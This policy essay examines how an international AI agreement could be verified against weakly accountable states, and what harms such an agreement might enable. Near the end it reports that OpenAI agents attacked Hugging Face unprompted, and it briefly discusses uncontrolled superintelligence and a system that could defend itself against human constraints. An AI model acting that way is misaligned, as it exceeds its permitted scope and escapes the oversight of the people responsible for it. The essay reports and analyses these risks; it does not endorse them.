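The first method uses security features in AI chips. With secure boot, a chip runs only system software that an approved party has signed. That software could log every job and sign the log, so inspectors could later confirm which code and data produced a model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, could let inspectors run agreed tests on a model without either side seeing the other's secrets.

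These features would give a clearer view than any other layer, and they depend more on chip companies than on the host government. But Baker and colleagues doubt that present versions would withstand a determined state. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in its own and a competitor's comparable technologies, and engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The approach is better suited to states that import their chips than to China, whose manufacturers would have to let foreign experts examine their designs.

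Network taps, the second layer, are separate devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips. Analysts compare the sample with what the declared job should have produced. Because a tap could also be used to spy, both sides would have to examine the design and take apart randomly chosen units. The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips.

One obstacle to verification is that neither side trusts the other's processors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of all the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. This would make declared data centres easier to check, but the method does not cover undeclared compute. Hidden data centres, probably the weakest point in verification in a closed state, would be as hard to find as before.

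The third layer works like a financial audit. Inspectors use sensor readings of physical signs such as power use to estimate how much computing the chips did. The operator declares its jobs, and inspectors re-run random segments on a separate cluster that both sides guard. If inspectors estimate 100 units of computing and the confirmed jobs account for 95, little is left for a secret project, but if the jobs account for only 60, the operator has to explain the other 40.

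Reported and measured computing never match exactly. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory might take 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice, in an example from Scher and Thiergart. Sensors therefore suit rules where a small amount of unexplained computing is harmless, and that amount shrinks as developers learn to get more from the same computing. Partial re-running is one to five years from use.

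For an agreement needed soon, Scher and Thiergart see promise in a cruder method. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering text queries does not. Inspectors could have the operator divide its chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. They could then use cameras and visits to check that nobody changes the wiring, without having to read any code. The method could probably be in place within a year using existing equipment, but it will become less reliable if developers learn to train over slow connections.

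They also make the more general point that access can often replace technology. If a monitoring device isn't ready, inspectors can stand in the building or read the code. This helps if the government cooperates, but the methods available soonest are also the ones an uncooperative government can most easily obstruct. Methods that would keep working without its daily help need years of development. An agreement signed in the next year or two would therefore have to rely on goodwill when its members had the least experience of one another.

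### What people and intelligence services can add

The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They need little new technology, and they work because large groups of people struggle to keep secrets.

Inspectors can interview engineers and managers and compare their accounts for inconsistencies. Scher and Thiergart suggest holding interviews in neutral settings and guaranteeing interviewees' safety. But an engineer whose family lives in the country being inspected has good reason to repeat the official account. Baker and colleagues say that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but they do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

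Intelligence gathering is the only layer of detection that does not need the host state's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would watch each other anyway, and smaller members might rely on one of them for intelligence. However, other members can't easily check a claim based on secret sources, and mistaken American claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion give them reason to hesitate.

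The table lists all six layers. The last column, dependence on the host, is inferred from how each method works, since Baker and colleagues do not rate it.

| Layer | What it observes | Who must cooperate | Readiness | Dependence on the host government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Code, data and results on each chip | Chip designers and manufacturers, plus operators for tamper checks | Basic versions exist but are probably not secure enough | Fairly low for imported chips, high for domestic ones |
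| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Data centre operators and equipment makers | Needs development | High during installation, lower afterwards |
| Sensors and re-running of jobs | Power use, and whether a second run gives the declared result | Operators, who must also supply job records | Needs development | High during installation, moderate afterwards |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and choose to report | Employees, and employers who let them meet inspectors | Could start soon | High |
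| Interviews | Contradictions in employees' accounts | Employees, and a government that lets them speak | Could start soon | Very high |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | Nobody in the host government | In use now | Low |

A government could block most of these methods by refusing entry, but the refusal would be visible. In nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, and an AI agreement could make refusal itself a breach. Quiet interference is more dangerous because it can go unnoticed. If employees all attend their interviews but are too frightened to speak openly, the inspectors will record no violations.

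### Protecting a whistleblower from the government

Frontier AI projects have many potential witnesses. Developers named 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, according to a count by Baker and colleagues. These lists probably leave out many people who might notice a violation, such as the staff who build and maintain the data centres.

Suppose 300 people know of a breach and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 0.78. If the government confines the knowledge to 30 people, the chance falls to 0.14. If 300 people know but fear reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report is 0.26. A capable police state can both keep the group small and frighten its members, and AI systems that write code reduce the number of people a project needs.

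Whistleblowers in democracies usually need protection from an employer, and the state can provide it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, even pays informants 10 to 30% of the fines their tips help it collect, and it paid out about $600 million in 2023. An employee who reports a secret government project in a weakly accountable state needs protection from the government itself, and local courts are unlikely to provide it.

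Whistleblowers have difficulty even contacting inspectors, because encrypted messages do not help someone who is working under a camera or on a computer that the state has compromised. Baker and colleagues therefore propose a building near the workplace, guarded by the inspectors, where employers would have to send relevant staff regularly. Every visit would last the same time, so neither attendance nor a long stay would single anyone out.

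In the building, employees could compare their employer's declarations with what they knew of their own work. They would use a computer whose screen neither the employer's nor the inspectors' representative could see. An employee who found a discrepancy could tell the inspectors what kind of violation it was and where to look, but could not hand over models, data or code. This restriction protects trade secrets, which may make a government more willing to accept the visits.

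An employer might send the wrong people to meet inspectors. Inspectors could check publications and social media, test whether the people sent have the knowledge their jobs require, and assess whether the number of staff is plausible. Any impostors could also report the deception.

The scheme hides a whistleblower among everyone who knew the secret, so its protection depends on how many people that is. An inspection of an undeclared cluster would leave the security service with 300 suspects if 300 employees knew its location, but only twelve if twelve did. Inspectors would sometimes have to wait for a second source before acting on a tip, and the forbidden project would continue in the meantime.

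Both papers propose asylum for whistleblowers. To be credible, the offer would probably have to cover close relatives, because a government that cannot reach the whistleblower can punish the family instead. The relatives would also need a way out before the authorities identified the whistleblower. Other member states would have to promise admission in advance and keep that promise after a change of government. They could pay rewards into foreign accounts, but only after independent confirmation of the report, since money also encourages false accusations.

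Inspectors could keep meeting employees who had visited them for years afterward, and demand an explanation if one lost a job or disappeared. An agreement could treat retaliation as a violation even if the employee's report was mistaken. These measures would make reporting safer for employees, but no one has tested them in a state that wanted them to fail. Baker and colleagues are unsure whether they would work against a government that divided up the work carefully and chose loyal staff.

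### How the layers combine

Several layers of detection can together reach the 0.75 detection probability required in the compliance model, even if no single layer does. If three layers each detect a breach with probability 0.4 and fail independently, the probability that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The probability that at least one detects it is therefore 0.784, just above the requirement.

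If the state silences one layer, the remaining two both miss a breach with probability 0.36, so the chance of detection falls to 0.64. In the compliance model, where the unaccountable leader gains 3 from cheating and loses 4 if detected, the expected loss drops from about 3.1 to about 2.6, which is less than the gain, so the leader again benefits from cheating. To tolerate the loss of any one layer, each of the three would have to detect a breach with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4.

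The figure of 0.4 is only an illustration, because no one has measured these probabilities for AI. The layers must also cover the same kind of breach for their chances of detection to combine. For example, a network tap in a declared data centre does not raise the chance of finding a hidden data centre.

The assumption that detection layers are independent is the one most likely to fail in a police state. A security service that keeps a project small and its staff afraid weakens whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence all at once. Suppose each of these three layers has a 70% chance of detecting a breach when secrecy is loose and a 10% chance when it is tight, and each condition holds half the time. Each layer then detects 40% of breaches on average. Together, the three detect 97% under loose secrecy but only 27% under tight secrecy, for an average of 62%. That is slightly less than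 the 64% that two fully independent layers would detect if each had the same 40% average.

Even 62% is too optimistic, because the government knows how good its secrecy is and can wait to cheat until secrecy is tight, when the chance of detection is 27%.

Members of an agreement would do better to combine detection methods with different weaknesses, such as chip tracking, sensors and foreign intelligence, than to add another way of questioning the same frightened employees. These methods can also strengthen one another. For example, a state needs engineers to defeat a hardware check, and any of them might reveal what it did.

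More layers also produce more false alarms. If three independent layers each produce a false alarm in 5% of years, members will face at least one in about 14% of years. In an open country, a court or parliamentary inquiry can help settle whether an alarm was real, but elsewhere members need an agreed sequence of steps. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate, and only later demand more intrusive checks, a temporary halt to computing or partial penalties.

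### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections or inspectorate. A member that suspected another of a violation could ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union co-sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its own biological weapons programme at about the time the treaty took effect in 1975. Much of the work went on in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. Biopreparat and the military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom did not know the programme's full purpose.

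In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away the hospital records. American intelligence suspected a leak, but some respected Western scientists found the official story plausible. Two local pathologists quietly kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. This was the kind of evidence a whistleblower programme is meant to collect, but they had no safe place to take it.

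The breakthrough came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for more than fourteen years. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and foreign experts visited several sites in 1991, where their hosts obstructed them. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992. An American-led team then travelled to Sverdlovsk and in 1994 published evidence that the victims of the 1979 anthrax outbreak there had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military facility.

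Large numbers of insiders were not enough to expose the programme. By the earlier arithmetic, if several thousand staff were informed and each had even a 0.1% chance of disclosing it, a leak would have been almost certain. Either the true chance was much lower or far fewer people understood the programme, and probably both were true.

While the Soviet government was hiding these weapons, it was also destroying missiles in front of American inspectors. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union and the United States eliminated nearly 2,700 intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles by 1991. They exchanged lists of their missiles, inspected each other's bases at short notice and watched the missiles being destroyed. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The later START treaty on long-range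 weapons had similar monitoring, which Scher and Thiergart cite as a precedent for monitoring data centres.

Soviet rulers were no more accountable at home for missiles than for anthrax, so domestic accountability cannot explain why the missile treaty worked and the biological weapons treaty failed. Inspection is part of the explanation, but Gorbachev also wanted the missile agreement, and a government that intends to comply finds inspection easier to accept. Missiles are also large and easy to count, while a fermentation tank can make vaccines one month and weapons the next. The obstruction in 1991 suggests that inspectors with the right to visit Biopreparat might still have missed a great deal.

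Training a frontier model, like building missiles, requires bulky, specialised equipment, but the finished weights are as easy to hide and copy as a bacterial culture. The missile inspections are therefore a better precedent for limiting training than for restricting who may possess the weights.

The missile treaty also shows the risk of ending inspections while a ban is still in force. Its inspections stopped in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a prohibited missile, which Russia denied.

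### Where "A Narrow Path" could fail in China

*A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, relies heavily on domestic regulators. Its first phase would pause work on the most powerful AI for twenty years and require licences for models above a certain size. National regulators with enough independence from politicians could stop training runs, revoke licences and prosecute offenders. A critique based on Chinese politics identifies four ways the plan could fail.

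Chinese regulators lack independence because they answer to ministries led by the Communist Party and face pressure from companies and local governments. A regulator might overlook a small omission in one report, then a weak safety test in the next, until it could no longer admit how far a laboratory had gone. One critique proposes settling for competence, transparency and outside oversight rather than independence, as China's civil nuclear industry does. Chinese nuclear authorities are not independent of the Party either, but IAEA inspectors work alongside them.

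Local officials could also undermine a promise that Beijing meant to keep. Their careers depend on growth and investment, so they have reason to protect a successful local AI company. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors, and enforcement improved only after Beijing sent its own inspectors. For AI, the critique suggests central inspections and international training for local staff, which would also let foreigners see how the rules worked in practice.

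Laboratories might evade the rules without any official's help. They could exploit gaps in the licensing thresholds or obtain unregistered chips, and a company's internal review board would be unlikely to stop them. Better logging and more secure chips would help. The critique also raises the possibility of using the Party committees already inside technology companies.

These committees might make companies and provinces more obedient, which would help a treaty if Beijing wanted to comply. But they would also help Beijing hide a violation. The Soviet biological weapons programme grew under central control. Foreign members would need checks that could detect violations by the central government, as well as checks that it carried out itself.

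The last danger is that Beijing itself decides to break the agreement. China will have less reason to comply once it no longer needs foreign chips and markets. The critique proposes building sanctions, access to technology and a share of the benefits into the agreement from the beginning, before a member is tempted to leave. It applies the same reasoning to the United States, which is already closer to self-sufficiency. Chinese self-sufficiency would also reduce what outsiders could detect, because fewer of the country's chips would appear in foreign factories' records.

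## Harms that can follow even when the agreement is kept

Even if inspectors confirm that a government has kept every training run below the agreed limit, it can use its permitted chips to identify people at a demonstration without breaking any rule. Cheating mainly hurts the other members, who gave something up in return for restraint, but a member that keeps the rules can still hurt its own citizens, exiles, or partners that depend on it. Better verification would not help any of them.

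An agreement that is kept could still contribute to harm in four ways. It could supply AI or chips that strengthen the police, require monitoring that rulers can turn on their opponents, bring money and recognition that help a regime stay in power, or make one state so necessary that it can demand concessions. The importance of each depends on how much the agreement adds to what the state could have done anyway.

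### Policing with permitted AI

A government that receives chips or access to a foreign model in return for joining could have a ministry or local contractor adapt them to match faces in camera footage or sort social media posts. Watching each person would then cost less, so the police would watch more people, and people who expect to be identified would stay away from protests. Smaller protests would also make it harder for citizens who would never have marched to tell how many others are unhappy, because a large crowd is one of the few signs of this in a censored country.

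The best evidence on the later steps comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines what local police bought after unrest. It combines news-based records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government procurement contracts and a list of 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms. One contract, from a police department in Heilongjiang province, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

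Police in China bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest preceded a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both, so the researchers also estimated the effect using only unrest they could predict from local weather and from whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in the country that day. This raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38. The method assumes that weather affects police purchases only through unrest, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

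They then tested whether the technology worked. Some weather makes unrest more likely, and the researchers compared its effect in places whose police had bought different amounts of facial recognition. Having bought one standard deviation more reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, and by about half when the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not have the same effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

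The standard error of the estimated reduction of a quarter is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. The weather was random, but the police chose how much AI to buy, and places that bought more may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The researchers also do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

The purchases also helped the AI industry. Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, including products for commercial customers. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. Demand for political control can therefore strengthen the industry that an agreement is meant to limit.

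A later study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), examined exports of the technology. The researchers searched company announcements and news reports and found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had 250 export deals and the United States 215. The researchers compared these deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics, to account for some countries trading more with each other in general.

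China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to the pattern in its other advanced exports. American sales showed no such difference. Autocracies and weak democracies, but not mature democracies, also imported more of the Chinese technology in years of unrest, with no sign of an increase beforehand.

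Countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest saw the quality of their elections decline. Beraja and colleagues think it more likely that governments seeking tighter control bought the technology and weakened elections at the same time than that the imports caused the decline. A similar but noisier decline accompanied imports from the United States, so excluding Chinese suppliers might not remove the problem.

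Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported more than the median amount during unrest, 1 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the other 23. If imports made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 11% of the time.

Both studies concern facial recognition, and their data end by 2021. General-purpose language models widen the problem because a government does not need a specialised supplier to use them. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) points out that state surveillance systems already involve several tasks these models can do, including classifying text, mapping social networks and writing code. It cites an OpenAI report that the company banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool and analyse screenshots announcing protests for Uyghur rights. *From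 Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance under any type of government, including democracies.

Some of the people harmed may live outside the member state, since governments also use AI to watch and intimidate exiles. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Is Powering Transnational Repression* explains that few cases come to light because the tools are secret and operate across borders, and because victims often take risks by reporting them. Having few known cases is therefore weak evidence that a member state is not targeting exiles.

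Surveillance may also backfire. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* suggests that tools of control may create the discontent they are meant to suppress, and that AI-generated misinformation can erode the trust that autocracies, too, depend on. This is compatible with the Chinese results, which concern whether unrest occurs in a given quarter, because anger could build for years without appearing in such data. But the regime could stay in power throughout those years, and its eventual fall would do little for anyone it imprisoned in the meantime.

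How much an agreement adds to a state's surveillance capacity depends on the country. China makes and exports its own facial recognition, so membership would add little to what its police can already buy. A state could gain much more if it cannot build such systems or if, like the Gulf monarchies, it relies on imported chips.

### Monitoring powers in a ruler's hands

Governments could also misuse the checks that make an agreement credible. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose especially demanding checks in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

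Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require official approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Governments would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. The authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

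A university laboratory or small company could easily own more than 16 such chips. Its government would then know where they were and, for medium-sized projects, could decide what it was allowed to train. Officials could use that power to favour loyal companies. They could also define forbidden research broadly and use the definition to prosecute an engineer for political reasons. The engineer could challenge the charge in a country with independent courts, but elsewhere the government could tell foreign critics that it was only enforcing the treaty.

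Other members might be slow to object when a government is too strict with its scientists. They want every signatory to watch its researchers closely, because a researcher who escapes notice could be working on a secret project. It is also hard to tell from abroad whether a government is being too strict or is just taking the agreement seriously.

Government monitoring of researchers can also undermine verification. The whistleblower schemes depend on engineers being able to speak to inspectors without their government's knowledge, but enforcing the research restrictions requires the government to know who the engineers are and what they do. A weakly accountable state could use this monitoring to intimidate potential whistleblowers. International inspectors could reduce this danger by keeping the interview records themselves and giving the government only what it needs to enforce a specific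 rule.

China already has extensive means of watching its scientists, so a treaty might do more to legitimize surveillance there than to increase the state's capacity for it. A government with a smaller security service might gain a register, trained staff and equipment that it could not have acquired alone.

### Revenue and recognition

Membership can help a regime stay in power even if the regime never misuses a chip. An agreement might bring foreign data centres, a share of the profits from AI, or easier access to technology. If the money goes to the state, rulers can use it to pay the army, reward supporters and keep taxes low. Citizens then have less bargaining power, because the government depends less on their taxes.

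Political scientists have long debated whether oil wealth hinders democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that it tended to. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to produce autocracy. Ross and a colleague later replied that the effect appeared only from the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began to keep much more of the revenue.

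If that reply is right, who receives the money matters more than the amount. Data centres, like oil fields, need enormous investment but few permanent workers. A foreign company that builds a data centre and pays ordinary taxes would probably change a country's politics less than a state-owned fund that takes most of the profit. In a rich oil state, both the taxes and the profit might be too small to affect politics for years.

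The harm from recognition is harder to measure. A ruler who joins the American and Chinese presidents for talks on AI safety can tell his subjects that the world accepts him. This worry has some support from research suggesting that organisations run by authoritarian governments can make democratisation less likely. But an AI agreement would also include democracies, and its meetings could give them opportunities to press for a prisoner to be released or a journalist to be let in. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger.

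### Hold-up by an indispensable partner

In economics, a hold-up problem occurs when one party makes an investment that is worth much less outside its relationship with another party, and that other party uses this to demand better terms.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre abroad and expects $12 billion of income after running costs. If it left, it could recover only $2 billion. Once the building is finished, the host government demands an extra $5 billion in fees. The company would still receive $7 billion by staying, compared with $2 billion by leaving, so it pays. It loses $3 billion on an investment that should have earned it $2 billion. If it had foreseen the demand, it would not have built there.

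An accountable government can do this too, but the company has a better chance of stopping it in that country's courts. The host might also ask for something other than money. Other members that rely on the data centre might agree to send back an exile, lift a sanction or stop criticising arrests, which would harm people who had no part in the bargain.

A vote gives a state the same kind of leverage when decisions need everyone's consent. Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, which required every member's approval. Turkey, which V-Dem classes as an autocracy, did not complete its approval until January 2024, a delay that broke no NATO rule. By then Sweden had tightened its terrorism laws and lifted restrictions on arms exports to Turkey. Within days of Turkey's decision, the US government approved a sale of F-16 fighter jets that Turkey had wanted for years.

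An AI agreement would give its members many occasions for this. Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge, initially consisting of the United States and China, and would limit the number of parties needed to change the rules so that the agreement can respond quickly. This would prevent dozens of smaller states from each demanding concessions. But other members could not easily outvote either founder, and each founder would know that the agreement could not work without it.

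Their consent might be needed often. According to the same proposal, better methods have historically reduced the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. The restrictions on research are meant to slow this trend, but if they didn't slow it enough, members would have to keep lowering the limit to maintain the same level of safety. A government that benefited from delay could ask for a concession each time.

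Hosting inspectors gives a state less leverage if the agreement already guarantees them entry. The host could still bargain when the inspectors' mandate came up for renewal, especially if they had trained local staff and installed equipment that would be hard to replace. Spare capacity in another country would reduce the leverage a state gains from hosting data centres, as would rules that let most members act without waiting for the last one to agree, but neither would make it possible to replace China or the United States.

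### Rulers who need fewer people

AI could weaken accountability even if a government never uses it to spy on anyone. Rulers have always depended on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to pay taxes. Because these people can refuse, rulers have to give them something in return, sometimes including rights. The computer scientist David Duvenaud and others argue that democracies have treated their citizens relatively well partly because they needed them. If machines did most of this work, citizens would lose much of their bargaining power.

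East Germany shows how a regime's need for people can limit its use of force. In 1989 its secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees in a country of some 16 million. On 9 October that year, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities had assembled a large force but did not use it, partly because local officials and commanders were unwilling to start a massacre without clear orders from Berlin. Automated police and weapons would have given those officials and commanders fewer chances to hesitate.

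Current evidence supports only the first step of this argument. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. But the departments still had plenty of officers who could disobey.

Automation also makes a ruler depend on new people, the engineers who maintain the data centres, update the models and control the passwords. They might be able to disable the police more easily than any general could. But the group that can remove the ruler would shrink, and its members would have more to lose by trying, because a ruler could watch a small number of engineers closely and pay them well. Capable AI might eventually take over the engineers' work as well.

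Some proposals would keep the leading states at roughly equal levels of AI capability so that none could dominate the rest. This would not prevent governments from becoming less accountable, because equality between states does not affect the balance of power between each government and its own people. If two rival states each replaced half their soldiers with machines, neither would gain a military advantage over the other, but each ruler would need only half as many soldiers to obey them.

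States with equal capabilities could still face pressure to automate. If two states have identical models, one might require a human official to approve each important decision, while the other lets the model decide and acts faster. If speed brings economic or military advantages, the more careful state has a reason to drop that requirement. A democracy could weaken its own checks in this way without any rival breaking the agreement. Limits on training would not prevent this if existing models were already good enough to replace the officials.

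### Whether unrestricted development would be worse

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their agreement, such as the centralised chips, monitored training and tracked researchers. But they believe the present course carries far more authoritarian risk. They argue that a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving "perhaps 1-10 individuals" in control of the most powerful technology in history. If the system did what these people wanted, others might never be able to remove them from power. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement would prevent this and give societies time to prepare.

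The comparison depends on several events occurring in sequence. Suppose that without an agreement there is an 80% chance that a company builds superintelligence, a 50% chance that its builders can then control it, and a 30% chance that they use it to take lasting power. The chance of permanent tyranny by this path is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 12%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the second matters a great deal to the argument because Scher and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone will know how to control such a system. If the chance of control is 10% instead of 50%, the chance of tyranny falls to 2.4%.

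Their pessimism about control therefore weakens their claim about authoritarianism but strengthens their case for the agreement. In the second example, there is a 72% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence that nobody controls, which they think would plausibly lead to human extinction. Anyone who shares that view has a good reason to accept the agreement even if it increases the risk of tyranny. The danger of a few all-powerful individuals should matter more to people who think control will be easy.

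The estimate of one to ten people is also uncertain. A company's executives depend on engineers, investors, electricity suppliers and a government that could seize their buildings. Several companies might also reach superintelligence at about the same time and limit one another's power. But a system that could do the engineers' work and defend itself would remove many of these constraints, possibly before outsiders understood what had happened. The number could therefore start above ten and fall quickly.

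A private company is the wrong starting point for China, because the Communist Party could take control of a Chinese superintelligence long before a company's founders could use it against the Party. Chinese citizens would face the same rulers with or without the agreement. The agreement would keep superintelligence out of those rulers' hands but give them some additional authority over chips and researchers. They already have a great deal of such authority, so the trade looks good for the citizens, provided that the limit on superintelligence holds.

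The exchange is less clear for people in a state with no prospect of building superintelligence. They too would be safer if nobody built it, but their government might receive chips, monitoring equipment and money it would otherwise lack, and they would feel the effects from the first year. The agreement would also leave existing AI in use and encourage safe, specialised applications. Facial recognition systems usually need far less computing than the proposed limits allow, so the police could keep improving them unless the members added a separate rule on government use of AI.

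Scher and colleagues suggest three kinds of safeguard: multilateral controls, narrowly defined powers and transparency. Their precedents are all American, including nuclear inspections, export controls and limits on publishing nuclear research. American courts and legislators can challenge an agency that exceeds its powers, although they have not always done so. In a weakly accountable state, a narrow definition of a power has no effect unless someone can enforce it, and people in the country may not dare to act on a published report of abuse. Only multilateral controls could work without help from inside the country, and only if the foreign members were willing to risk losing the state's cooperation by objecting when it harms its own people.

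## Which states to admit, and to which tasks

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties with different obligations. Five may keep nuclear weapons, while the rest promise never to acquire any and accept inspections to verify this. An AI agreement could also give its members different tasks. Its founders would decide which governments may sign and then, for each one, whether it only reports incidents or also obeys limits, hosts chips and inspectors, or votes on the rules. The heavier tasks may be too dangerous to give to a government that nobody at home can hold to account, even if it is a tolerable partner for the lighter ones.

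Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 all favor admitting China eventually, but they differ widely on when it should join and how much it should be able to decide.

### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would start with the democracies because he expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing an army from the Second World War. He also warns that AI could make autocratic repression permanent. If both predictions are right, the first aim of an agreement should be to keep autocrats from taking the lead, and a treaty with China as an equal partner might give up that aim from the start.

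Members of the coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety testing, defend one another and spread the economic benefits of AI. Amodei hopes these benefits will draw in less democratic governments that are willing to meet the coalition's standards.

One of those standards concerns repression and would require safeguards like the ones Amodei proposes for the United States, where autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts and legislatures and the police could not use them at all. A weakly accountable state would find this hard to satisfy in practice. The United Arab Emirates could pass a law that made its drones obey court orders, but the law would only constrain the government if judges dared to issue those orders. The coalition would have to accept laws that are not enforced or exclude most autocracies until their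 institutions changed. The standard could also become a problem for the United States, whose checks on the executive have weakened, and the essay has no procedure for a founder that stops meeting it.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the month before, describes what a democratic lead might achieve. In the first of its two scenarios, the United States tightens its export controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, and it gains a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the second, it does neither, and Chinese developers catch up. Anthropic expects a close race to lead companies to release models with less testing and to make governments more reluctant to regulate. The company supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

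A lead gives a coalition time to be careful. If the coalition is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of its rival's pace, it stays ahead for *L*/(1 − *s*) months. At half the rival's pace, a six-month lead lasts one year and a 24-month lead lasts four. This calculation holds only if the rival's pace does not depend on the coalition's. If Chinese developers keep up partly by distilling American models, as Anthropic believes, they would slow down somewhat when there were fewer new models to copy.

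There is less evidence that talks go best from a position of strength. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. It signed the first SALT agreements in 1972, after it had largely caught up in long-range missiles. But the two countries and Britain had agreed to a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, when the American arsenal was much larger, so parity was not always necessary. By 1972 each side could also use satellites to count the other's missiles without its permission, which may have mattered as much as the balance of forces.

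Amodei's premise also gives China a reason to resist. If being three years behind is as bad as he says, no Chinese government would willingly accept it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade unless China accepts a mutual deal. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how Beijing would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

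Anthropic has a commercial interest in export controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies have used fear of China to argue for looser regulation and military contracts. Anthropic is somewhat unusual among them, because Amodei's essay asks for stricter regulation of firms like his own. Its commercial interest is still a reason to want independent evidence about how large the lead is and how China would respond to a bigger one.

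By September 2026 Amodei was more worried about speed. He thought AI was beginning to accelerate its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing down in three steps. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-level access. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

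The third step changes the terms on which an autocracy can take part. In June, a government had to meet the coalition's standards, including the one on repression, before it could share in the benefits. In September, Amodei's stated concern about coordinating with authoritarian governments was whether others could verify their compliance. China could address that concern without becoming any freer. Amodei still wants to keep the American lead, and he expects a coordinated slowdown to preserve it.

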